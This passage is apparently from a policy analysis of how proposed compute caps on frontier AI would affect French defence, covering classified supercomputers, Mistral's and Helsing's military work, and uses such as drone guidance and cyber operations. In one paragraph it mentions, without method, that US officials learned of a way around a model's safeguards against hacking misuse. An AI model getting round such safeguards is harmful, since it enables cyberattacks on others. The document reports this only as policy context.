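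More is public about EXA1-HE, which shows the scale on which the French state buys classified computers. It has 477 nodes and a peak speed of 104 petaflops, or about 218 teraflops per node. Those speeds are for the precise 64-bit arithmetic that physicists need, in which one of its Nvidia chips can reach at most 67 teraflops. Each node must therefore hold about four chips, for a total of roughly 1,900. Asgard could be smaller than this and still be Europe's most powerful classified machine dedicated to AI, because EXA1-HE is mainly for simulation.

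Rondepierre's remark that retraining a large language model in "reasonable time" would occupy the ministry's whole computer also suggests a modest machine. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example from scratch would take 174 days on 1,000 chips, 58 days on 3,000 or 17 days on 10,000. His remark seems to fit the first two figures better than the third. This is weak evidence, because he did not say what size of model he meant and he was speaking before HPE and Orange had delivered Asgard.

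All this suggests that the machine has between 1,000 and a few thousand chips, with 10,000 as an extreme case. The table shows how long a single training run would take if it used the entire machine.

| Training compute | 1,000 chips | 3,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 23 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
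| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 96 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 2.6 years | 290 days |

These times are two and a half times as long as those Scher and colleagues give for the same number of chips, because their estimates assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and slightly higher utilisation.

### Which caps would affect it

The strictest proposals would clearly cover Asgard. Even the smallest plausible version could exceed the 2025 draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training in about a month. The draft's lower limit for existing models, 10²³ FLOP, would probably matter more, since AMIAD is more likely to adapt a model than to build one. A machine with 1,000 chips would reach that limit in three days. Any run above 10²² FLOP, which the same machine could reach overnight, would need foreign approval.

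Much of AMIAD's work would still fit under these limits. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take 1,000 chips about four hours. Training a specialised billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of sensor data would take them 25 minutes. The agency could no longer adapt a large model very thoroughly or train one of its own.

A cap set at the frontier would be much harder for Asgard to reach. Developers seldom publish the compute used to train their newest models, but dozens of models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the frontier at the end of 2026 is probably around 10²⁶. With 1,000 chips, Asgard would need eight years to train a model that size, and its hardware would be obsolete well before the run ended. With 3,000 chips, it would need more than two and a half years. Only the implausibly large version could finish within a year, and only if the ministry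 used the machine for nothing else.

A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP is the hardest case to judge. A machine with 3,000 chips could exceed it in just over three months, so the cap would prohibit a training run that Asgard is physically capable of. But there is no public sign that the ministry wants to do such a run, and sharing the machine makes one less likely still, because it would take more than nine months on a third of the chips.

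These comparisons will become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 will produce a model roughly as capable as one that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Asgard, or a successor no larger, could then train a model as capable as today's frontier models in about a month. Governments that wanted to limit capabilities rather than compute would have to keep lowering the cap, so a cap that did not restrict the French machine when France signed could do so a few years later. A careful negotiator might therefore ask for a military exemption even if the initial cap would not affect the machine.

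Another classified machine, EXA1-HE, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if it has the estimated 1,900 chips. The nuclear weapons division intends to use it for AI as well as simulation, according to its programme director's statement in Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*. If a treaty required states to declare their large clusters, France would probably be even more reluctant to let inspectors near EXA1-HE than near Asgard.

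### The civilian plans are much larger

On 2 December 2026 European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven countries, including France, set up with the European Commission. Private partners, among them AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. (A GPU is the type of chip most often used as an AI accelerator, so one GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour.)

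This is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. On the same assumptions as before, they could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for one training run at around the current frontier. In practice the laboratory will probably divide the time among many experiments, since it wants to look beyond large language models. The promised computing time is substantial but not enormous by the standards of public science. Researchers requested 171 million GPU-hours on France's public supercomputers in 2025, according to GENCI, the body that provides them. The two totals are only roughly comparable, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

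In November, President Emmanuel Macron called for much more computing capacity, one gigawatt in Europe before the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years. That is about 25 times what the defence ministry plans to spend on AI by 2030. *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026) reports that he wants to reserve part of Europe's capacity for European companies and expects the new capacity to keep Mistral in the competition.

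An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a gigawatt could power around 700,000 of them. The table compares this with EFAI and a version of Asgard with 3,000 chips. Chips in 2028 should do more per watt, so the last row is probably too low.

| Computing capacity | Training compute in a year | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Asgard, if it has 3,000 chips | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 years |
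| EFAI | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months |
| One gigawatt | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 days |

The gigawatt of capacity will probably be spread over several data centres, and splitting a single training run between distant sites is difficult. But even a tenth of that capacity could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six weeks.

A cap at the frontier would therefore constrain Macron's civilian plan long before it constrained Asgard. Exempting the defence ministry's own computers would not help that plan. If France objected to such a cap, commercial ambition would be a more likely reason than the needs of its classified machine. The ministry would still have an indirect interest in the cap through Mistral.

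## Mistral, Helsing and the firms that supply military AI

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, supplies the French defence ministry with general-purpose AI models, but most of its business is civilian. Its customers include the bank HSBC and the carmaker BMW. Defence brought in 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue in May 2026, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). A limit on civilian AI could therefore affect the armed forces through their supplier, even if the treaty exempted every military site.

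### From protocol to contract

Rondepierre signed a cooperation protocol with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, on 4 March 2025 at the École polytechnique, where Lecornu was opening AMIAD's research group. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), the protocol covers joint research, on subjects such as robotics and models that run inside equipment, and adapting certain products so that the forces can use them at scale. The ministry did not name the products or give a budget.

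Nine months later, on 16 December 2025, the ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement for purchases, which it announced on 8 January 2026. A framework agreement sets the terms on which many buyers can place orders, so it does not show how much the ministry will buy. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) points out that this agreement also lets the ministry add new tools over time instead of committing to a single system.

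The agreement is open to the armed forces, all the ministry's directorates and services, and public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service (Marchandon (2026), in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The commission designs France's nuclear warheads but also does a great deal of civilian research, so its inclusion does not show that anyone uses Mistral's models for nuclear weapons.

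Mistral said the models would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune them on defence data. It is unclear whether Asgard is part of that infrastructure. With the models on French machines, the ministry would hold a copy of the parameters. Mistral could stop sending it new models, but could not easily disable the ones already installed on an isolated military network. Most American frontier models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut a customer off.

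Besides drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, the forces could use Mistral's software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and combine data from different sources. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told AFP that this is very useful in a military headquarters. Army Recognition suggests, based on Mistral's product range, that soldiers could also use the models to translate technical manuals, search maintenance records and make scanned field reports searchable. It is unclear how many soldiers use any of these tools.

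The ministry has not disclosed the value of the agreement, but Mistral's revenue gives a rough upper bound. Its annualised revenue was just over $400 million in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. If 10–15% of that came from defence, the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg together accounted for $40–60 million a year. That would rise to $100–150 million if Mistral reached its target of $1 billion by the end of 2026 and the defence share stayed the same. Either way, the French agreement is probably a fairly small part of the roughly €290 million the ministry plans to spend on AI in an average year.

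### Who decides how the forces use the models

Public accounts of the agreement mention no limits on what the armed forces may do with Mistral's models. The contract is not public and might contain some, but Mensch's remarks suggest that it does not. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP in May 2026. He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to make those choices, and that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers. He also promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation".

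If Mistral keeps to this, only the law or the ministry's own policy can restrict the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, tried to bar the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's chief scientific officer, is somewhere in between, at least in tone. According to École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military*, he told students that engineers as well as soldiers have to think about their responsibility.

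Mensch's position suits a ministry that wants to use AI without anyone else's permission. A French government that had just avoided giving a supplier a veto over its use of AI would be unlikely to welcome giving one to foreign inspectors.

### Helsing and its partnership with Mistral

Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, develops software for weapons and military vehicles. It also makes the HX-2, a strike drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the company has supplied Ukraine with strike drones designed to resist jamming (Rozouvan, 2025, *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*). Helsing has also worked on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet. Investors valued the company at €5 billion in 2024 (The Next Web, 2025).

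In September 2025 Helsing agreed to combine its Altra software with a command system from the Danish company Systematic, so that fewer operators could control more drones as they find and strike targets (Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*).

Helsing and Mistral announced their partnership on 10 February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris. They planned to develop vision-language-action models to help military vehicles and aircraft interpret their surroundings, communicate with operators in ordinary language and support faster decisions. In its press release, Helsing (2025) presented the plan as a way to improve cooperation between people and AI on the battlefield. The companies gave no timetable or budget and named no customer.

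There has been little public sign of progress since. In November 2025, Mistral AI's *KI für Deutschland* (2025) said that the two companies were "accelerating" the work. The following April, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) still described only the work's aims. No finished model, field trial or order is on the public record. The work may be secret or at an early stage.

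The French ministry is not a party to Mistral's partnership with Helsing. Its own protocol with Mistral covers similar subjects, so AMIAD might benefit from what Mistral learns in the partnership, but there is no public evidence that it has.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs a command for a machine. Suppose an operator tells a drone to follow a road and stay clear of buildings. The first part of the model, a vision encoder, divides a picture from the drone's camera into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers that describes its content. The model also converts each word of the instruction into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then processes the two sets together, so the word "road" can affect how much weight the network gives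 to the squares that show a road.

The vision-language-action model now predicts the next movement, as a chatbot predicts the next word of its answer. The movement might be a turn of five degrees to the left and a slight climb. Some models choose from a fixed list of small movements, while others calculate the exact figures. A conventional autopilot then adjusts the motors to carry out the movement. The camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats, usually several times a second.

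Developers generally start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, so it can recognise roads and buildings. They then fine-tune it on recordings of people operating the machine. Each recording pairs the camera footage and the instruction with the operator's actions. Developers hope the model will combine the two kinds of knowledge and follow instructions that no recording covers.

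These models are usually small because they have to run on the machine itself. If a drone depended on a distant server, an enemy could stop it by jamming the link. Even a working link causes delays, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in half a second.

Memory and electricity are limited too. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, or 3.5 gigabytes if engineers compress each parameter to 4 bits, which a compact onboard computer can hold. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes in the 16-bit format. That is more than two H100 chips can hold, and each chip can draw 700 watts, far more than a small drone can spare. Mistral already makes models suited to this work. Its Ministral 3 models can run on a single graphics processor, according to TechRepublic, although many such processors are still too large and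 use too much power for a drone.

A cap at the frontier would not stop anyone from training models this small. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning that model on 30 billion tokens of recordings takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even the 2025 draft treaty would leave the fine-tuning unrestricted, though the original training would need foreign approval.

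Small models benefit from large ones, however. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's output. This technique, called distillation, can teach the small model more than raw data would. If a cap stopped Mistral from training larger models, its small ones could still improve for a while, but they would have no better model to learn from. The cap would therefore affect drones, though probably slowly and modestly.

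### The older contractors

Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that his agency has to learn to work with the companies that supply defence AI, which are different from the ministry's usual main contractors. The usual contractors are still important. Thales and Safran, a maker of aircraft engines and military equipment, are both involved in Arcadia. Unlike Mistral, a newcomer to defence, they know the sensors, vehicles and command posts that a model has to work with.

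Airbus has chosen Mistral as a supplier of AI models. The two companies announced a five-year partnership in May 2026 that includes Airbus's defence operations, and in November they extended their cooperation to cybersecurity (La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026)). The ministry may therefore come to depend on Mistral both through its own contract and through the equipment it buys from Airbus.

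The DGA is trying to make suppliers easier to replace. It is rewriting its contract terms to require open systems that can integrate AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). The ministry could then replace one component, such as a Mistral model in a command system, without asking the original contractor to rebuild the rest.

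But the new model would have to come from an American or Chinese developer, because Mistral is the only EU company with competitive language models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code for security flaws, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. He was speaking in his company's interest, but the ministry's own statements on sovereignty also support avoiding such dependence.

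The ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines without Beijing's permission, though French officers might not trust it with secrets. In any case, an international cap would also apply to American and Chinese developers, so the ministry could not avoid it by changing supplier.

### How a civilian limit reaches the armed forces

A general-purpose model reaches French officers in three stages. Mistral trains it, mostly for civilian customers. Mistral or AMIAD then fine-tunes it on defence data, and finally the forces run it on French machines. Almost all the training compute goes into the first stage.

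An exemption for military sites would cover only the last two stages, and most proposed caps would allow much of that work anyway. The exemption would not cover Mistral's training runs, which are most likely to exceed a cap.

Mistral's planned data centres would take it well past all the proposed thresholds. It intends to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, Howcroft and Marchandon reported in May 2026. One of the smaller sites, at Les Ulis near Paris, is planned to have 10 megawatts. The table compares these plans with a 3,000-chip version of Asgard, using the same assumptions as before.

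| Training compute | Asgard, 3,000 chips | Les Ulis, about 7,000 chips | 200 megawatts, about 140,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 days | 4 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 96 days | 41 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 years | 13 months | 20 days |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because Mistral will rent some of the capacity to other AI developers and use more of it to serve customers. It also may not be able to combine all its sites for one training run. But even a tenth of the 200 megawatts could power a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under seven months. A cap at that level would restrict the ministry's main supplier of general-purpose models while hardly affecting Asgard.

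The ministry could try to do Mistral's work itself. Under an exemption, a version of Asgard with 3,000 chips could train the 100-billion-parameter model from scratch in about two months if it did nothing else. AMIAD would also need people who know how to train such models, and Rondepierre has said he cannot match private salaries.

Alternatively, the ministry could pay Mistral to train models for defence alone. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. The ministry could easily afford the first. The second would cost more than twice what Mistral was earning from all its defence customers in early 2026, before counting salaries, data and failed experiments. The armed forces now get their general-purpose models fairly cheaply because civilian customers pay most of the development costs. If a treaty let Mistral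 train large models only for defence, it could no longer sell those models to civilian customers, and the ministry would have to cover far more of the cost.

Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced a €3 billion fundraising round in September 2026, describes frontier research as the foundation of the company's products and of the sovereignty it sells. This is a pitch to investors, but it describes the business accurately. A bank's assistant and a naval planning tool can be built on the same general model, and both improve when Mistral trains a better one.

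Under a cap, the armed forces would keep their existing models but lose later improvements. That would conflict with AMIAD's strategy, which, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, is to keep deploying the best available solutions while preserving sovereignty.

### Does defence revenue make Mistral oppose limits?

Mistral has been hostile to calls for a slowdown. In June 2026 Mensch said that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic wanted would simply stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September the company accused some developers of using the debate to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Later that month Mensch told CNBC that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, 2026). In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if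 it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026).

These arguments are about competition and European independence, not defence. Mistral does not reject every safety commitment. It signed the Paris Call in November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Mensch did use a defence argument in May, after Pope Leo XIV criticised the use of AI in war and called for international rules to slow the arms race. He replied that Europe needs its own capabilities as long as threatening adversaries use AI. The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026) read this as an argument against unilateral restraint. Like Rondepierre's, the argument is weaker against a treaty that France could verify. Mensch was also defending the military use of AI, which a compute cap would not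 prohibit.

Mistral's finances suggest that defence is at most a secondary motive for opposing a cap on frontier AI, and that the company would probably oppose one even if it had no military customers. In early 2026 it was earning revenue at an annual rate of about $350 million from civilian customers and about $50 million from defence. Much of the defence work consists of running and adapting existing models, which could continue under a cap. The greater threat would be to Mistral's growth. The company said in May that it was working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in every intellectual field. In September investors valued it at more than €21 billion, over 50 times its early 2026 revenue rate. They are presumably paying for what Mistral might become, which a strict cap would make much harder to achieve.

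Mistral's attitude to a cap on frontier AI might depend on where governments set it. A cap just above today's best models would hold back the American leaders while Mistral caught up. Mistral would fare much worse under a cap below those models, because OpenAI and Anthropic could keep the models they had already trained and Mistral could not lawfully match them. Mensch's complaint that regulation protects the leaders is therefore a good objection to the lower cap but a poor one to the higher cap.

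The defence business could grow, which would strengthen the military motive. In June 2026 Mistral was preparing to send a team to Kyiv, with support from the French defence mission, to seek access to Ukrainian combat data (Intelligence Online, *Mistral AI avance ses pions à Kiev*, 2026). Few other AI developers have comparable data, which could make Mistral's models considerably more useful to armies.

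For now, Mistral's military work probably matters more for the influence it brings than for the income. A company that supplies the armed forces can tell ministers that a cap would weaken French defence, and it would be partly right, whatever its motive. The French state also has a financial interest in Mistral, because its public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a shareholder. If France seemed likely to sign a treaty anyway, Mistral would have good reason to ask for a military exemption that covers suppliers, so that it could keep training large models for the ministry and hold its research team together. It has not publicly asked for such an exemption.

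## Whether French defence needs frontier models

A limit on frontier AI would harm French defence only where the armed forces need better models than the limit would allow. Much military work needs only a small specialised model. For other work, an open-weight general-purpose model fine-tuned on military data may be good enough. A task needs a frontier model if neither can do it well, or if an opponent with a better model would win. The harm also depends on whether France has to train the model itself or only run it, because most proposed caps restrict training but not inference.

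The ministry does not publish test results for its models, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from the limits of military hardware and from what other governments have bought or tried to control.

### Perception and guidance

Drones and vehicles need models that recognise objects, follow a target or hold a course without a radio link. The hardware limits the size of these models. *The Drone War* (2026), a Sénat report by three senators, lists onboard computing power, energy and heat among the constraints on embedded AI.

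An extreme example is the network that engineers at the French space agency, CNES, developed for the CO3D satellites. It labels each part of an image by what it shows. The versions used on the ground have 10 million to 36 million parameters, while the one on board has 200,000, according to Coggiola, Bruno and colleagues (2025), in *IA embarquée*. A drone can carry more computing power than a satellite, since its chips do not have to survive radiation in space. But even the largest ground version is about 200 times smaller than a language model with 7 billion parameters.

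Training a network of this kind takes little compute. Suppose each image takes 300 billion operations to process during training, and engineers run a million images through the network a hundred times. The total is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300 of the lowest threshold in the 2025 draft treaty.

The war in Ukraine has made this kind of AI more urgent. Jamming is so heavy along parts of the front that drones increasingly have to steer themselves, and the Sénat report estimates that an adversary takes six weeks on average to counter a new technology. An army therefore has to retrain its models often, which requires recent recordings and quick engineers more than a large computer.

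The main exception is the vision-language-action models that Mistral and Helsing are working on, whose progress a cap would eventually slow.

### Documents and intelligence

Intelligence analysts receive far more text, images and recordings than they can examine. A fine-tuned open-weight model can translate and summarise this material, or pick out the parts an analyst should see first. For this work, training on military data may matter more than a higher score on general tests. According to the Assemblée nationale record of the January 2025 hearing, Rondepierre told deputies that few of Mistral's other customers work on satellite images or hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The training data of a frontier model, drawn mostly from the internet, probably includes few images of either kind.

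French defence mostly needs compute for inference, which takes much less than training. Reading text with a finished model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training on the same text takes. A model with 100 billion parameters would use 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to read a billion tokens, or about 7,500 books. Sixteen H100s could do that in roughly nine hours at 40% utilisation. The 2025 draft would not require France to declare a cluster that small.

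A frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes, especially when the answer depends on clues scattered across many documents. It is unclear how much this would help French analysts. They would prefer the better model, but most of this work does not seem to require it.

### Planning and command

Software for commanders combines reports from many sensors, ranks them by importance and suggests what to do next. The Sénat report groups France's Arcadia with the American Maven and Ukraine's Delta as systems that connect sensors, weapons and command posts. Much of their value comes from those connections. Ukraine has Delta but no frontier developer, which suggests that an army can build a useful command system without a domestic frontier developer, although Delta may use foreign models.

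A language model could also draft and criticise plans, and a stronger model should do both better. A plan to move a brigade depends on fuel, bridges, ammunition and timing, and one bad assumption can ruin it. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, the whole plan is sound only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. The real gap would be smaller, because staff officers check plans and a model can correct some of its own errors.

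The need for speed favours smaller models. Rondepierre told the deputies that one purpose of military AI is to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, though he warned that people could not keep up if the cycle shrank to nothing. Large models usually answer more slowly and need more hardware, a serious drawback at a field command post. A headquarters in France could more easily wait for a better answer.

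For now, planning probably needs a good open-weight model and a lot of ordinary software. Frontier models might become important as they get better at long tasks, and France would again need them mainly for inference.

### Cyber operations

To find an unknown flaw in a program, an AI agent reads the code and guesses where it might fail. It then writes an input that should cause the failure, runs the program and uses the result to improve its guess. A serious attack may require several flaws in sequence, so the chance of failure again compounds with each step.

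The opponent's model matters more in cyber defence than in the other kinds of work, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw in a military network that a French model missed. Software that recognises tanks does not get worse when a rival trains a larger language model.

Events in June 2026 suggest that frontier models have a real advantage. The American government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that frontier models were about to change how companies find and fix flaws, and that the order cut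 short defenders' early experiments.

Anthropic argued that the order was excessive. It said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and its argument covers only that demonstration, not everything Mythos can do.

Fine-tuned open-weight models can still sort security alerts and detect faked videos. To find new flaws in its own code, France would want the best model it could get, which at present would probably be a foreign one. In *IA et souveraineté européenne*, a written question to the government, the deputy Marietta Karamanli noted that several European projects in cybersecurity and threat detection already rely on models from outside Europe. If France insists on a domestic model, someone in France has to train one near the frontier. Cyber operations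 are the only one of these uses for which such a model looks close to a military requirement.

### The argument from rivals

Countries that adopt a new military technology early tend to gain an advantage. *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), from the Estonian defence research centre ICDS, applies this lesson to AI and warns that Europe risks falling behind. Recent wars seem to support the lesson. According to the Sénat report, Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 drones a day, and drones cause 80% of Russian losses there. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the first battle won by robotic systems alone. A witness told a 2026 hearing of the Assemblée nationale that armed forces have used AI very widely for targeting in Iran.

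The Pentagon's behaviour is better evidence that armies want frontier models in particular. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", even in the most sensitive military and intelligence work. It could have paid for any number of small specialised models, so it evidently thought a frontier model could do something they couldn't.

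France is already well behind the United States in AI development. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024 and France produced three, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. If France stopped training larger models while others continued, it might need years to rebuild its teams and computing capacity.

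A defence ministry also has a more general reason to keep its options open. The next generation of models might write only slightly better summaries, or it might find flaws in the networks that control an air defence system, so a mistake about what it can do could have serious consequences.

The three senators make a similar argument about autonomous weapons. They argue that human control must not put France at a technological disadvantage against less restrictive competitors, and that France should not rule out any area of research for defensive purposes. A minister who opposed a compute cap could easily use the same argument, though the senators were not discussing one.

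The argument from rivals has two weaknesses when applied to frontier training. First, the evidence from Ukraine is mostly about drones, which run small models, and the ability to make drones in enormous numbers. Second, neither Russia nor Iran is a leading developer of frontier models. China is, but the 2025 draft would bind it as one of the two leading parties. Rivals are therefore a strong reason for France to reject a limit that leaves them free, but a much weaker one if they also have to obey it.

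### Suppliers that can withdraw access

A company that sells AI to an army may refuse to allow certain uses. Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military work, according to DW. When it refused to lift its ban on using its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

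In August 2026 a federal judge in California permanently blocked Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while it considered a separate case, according to MeriTalk. After the California ruling, a senior official insisted that the designation still stood, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

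Anthropic had limited power over the Pentagon. Its head of public sector told the court under oath that the Pentagon's copy of Claude ran on an isolated system, where the company could neither switch it off nor update it without the Pentagon's knowledge. Anthropic could refuse new terms, but the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and by June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

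France would find such a move harder because it has only one domestic supplier of competitive language models, Mistral. But Mistral lets its customers decide how to use its models, and the models run on French machines, so the Pentagon dispute is a good argument for the arrangement France already has. It is much weaker evidence on whether those models must be at the frontier.

The June order is more worrying for France because it came from a government and took effect at once. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and disabled both models for all customers the same day. Its other models stayed available. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, but the commerce secretary said it could reimpose them (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A small group of American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back first.

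That month, Albertini asked the government in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* what France could rely on if a foreign power cut off access again. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, replied that in fields such as defence "we must depend only on ourselves". This is the clearest official statement of the supplier argument, but Lescure was defending investment in French and European AI and did not mention a limit on training. There is no public sign that French forces were using either model.

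Lescure pointed to a decision that Lecornu, by then prime minister, had announced on 16 June. The DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, would replace Palantir's data-analysis software with software from the French company ChapsVision. Lecornu said he did not want France to depend on partners who could "turn off the tap" of access to AI (Euronews, 2026). The DGSI had used Palantir for ten years and had renewed the contract for three more only the previous December.

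Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that the DGSI's move away from Palantir is likely to take several years, and that Palantir says its contract remains fully in force. The DGSI belongs to the interior ministry, so this is not a case of military dependence, but a military command system could be just as hard to replace.

France's ability to leave Palantir depends little on frontier models, so a compute cap would hardly affect it. The ChapsVision platform takes in text, images, video and audio so that analysts can search them together, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS*. Engineers can build most of this system without training a large model. The harder part is probably moving ten years of data and working habits to new software. Other French suppliers may also be available.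 In a written question that April, the deputy Hadrien Clouet (2026) named Thales and Comand AI, a company that makes AI tools for commanders.

Ukraine's experience with Starshield, the military satellite network of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is another warning about depending on suppliers. Kyiv has faced restrictions on its access since 2022, according to Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?*. Musk says Washington, not SpaceX, was responsible for any disruption. An American company representative quoted in the article thinks armies need only be "sovereign enough", not completely sovereign.

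By that standard, France can protect most of its military work by holding good models on its own machines. The exception is work that needs better models, which at present is mainly cyber operations. A cap set below today's best models would legally bar Mistral from ever catching up with them, leaving France's cyber operations indefinitely dependent on access that Washington has already withdrawn once. This is the most serious security objection France could make to a cap that binds everyone.

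### What France could do without the frontier

If a treaty stopped new training, the models French forces already hold would gradually go out of date. A model trained in 2026 will have no information about a missile that enters service in 2029. But analysts can describe the missile in the prompt, and AMIAD can fine-tune the model on new recordings. Rondepierre said his agency already audits outside products for security and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. The agency would have more time for these audits if new models arrived less often.

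Other problems, such as a shortage of drones, hold the French forces back more than the quality of their AI models. The Sénat report said they had only a few thousand drones and had spent 28% of the money allocated to drones for 2024 to 2030. France secured €15.1 billion from SAFE, an EU defence funding scheme, and earmarked none of it for AI. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent need for the most capable models, but it does not prove that the government thinks AI unimportant, since the national budget also pays for it.

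Getting data to the models is another problem. Gulf News reported that Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, who leads NATO's digital transformation, told a conference in November 2026 that the bottleneck is often "not technology, but permission". He meant secrecy classifications, national rules and decisions about whom to trust. A better model does not help with summarising a report if the rules forbid loading the report into it.

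A cap that binds rivals would also reduce how much French defence needs frontier models. French cyber defenders want these models largely because attackers may have them. If nobody is allowed to train a more capable model, the defenders no longer have to keep up with a new one every few months.

This argument has limits too, because attackers could still improve the software around existing models without any training, for example by running many copies at once. Criminals would keep the open-weight models they had downloaded. A state might also train a better model in secret, so France would have to trust the treaty's verification before it gave up the ability to respond.

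### Three kinds of limit

The effect of a limit on French defence depends on how strict it is and which countries it binds. The table compares a compute cap that binds all the major powers, a moratorium on developing and selling frontier AI that binds the same powers, and a cap that binds France but not the United States or China. The last could result from a European agreement that the United States and China declined to join, or from a global treaty that they ignored.

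| Military use | Cap that binds everyone | Moratorium that binds everyone | Cap that binds France only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and guidance | Almost no effect | Little effect, unless the ban covers autonomous weapons | Small loss that grows slowly |
| Documents and intelligence | Existing tools keep working but improve more slowly | No new models, and perhaps no support for old ones | Moderate loss |
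| Planning and command | Little loss now, perhaps more later | Similar, with a risk to systems still under development, such as Arcadia | Moderate loss now, perhaps a serious one later |
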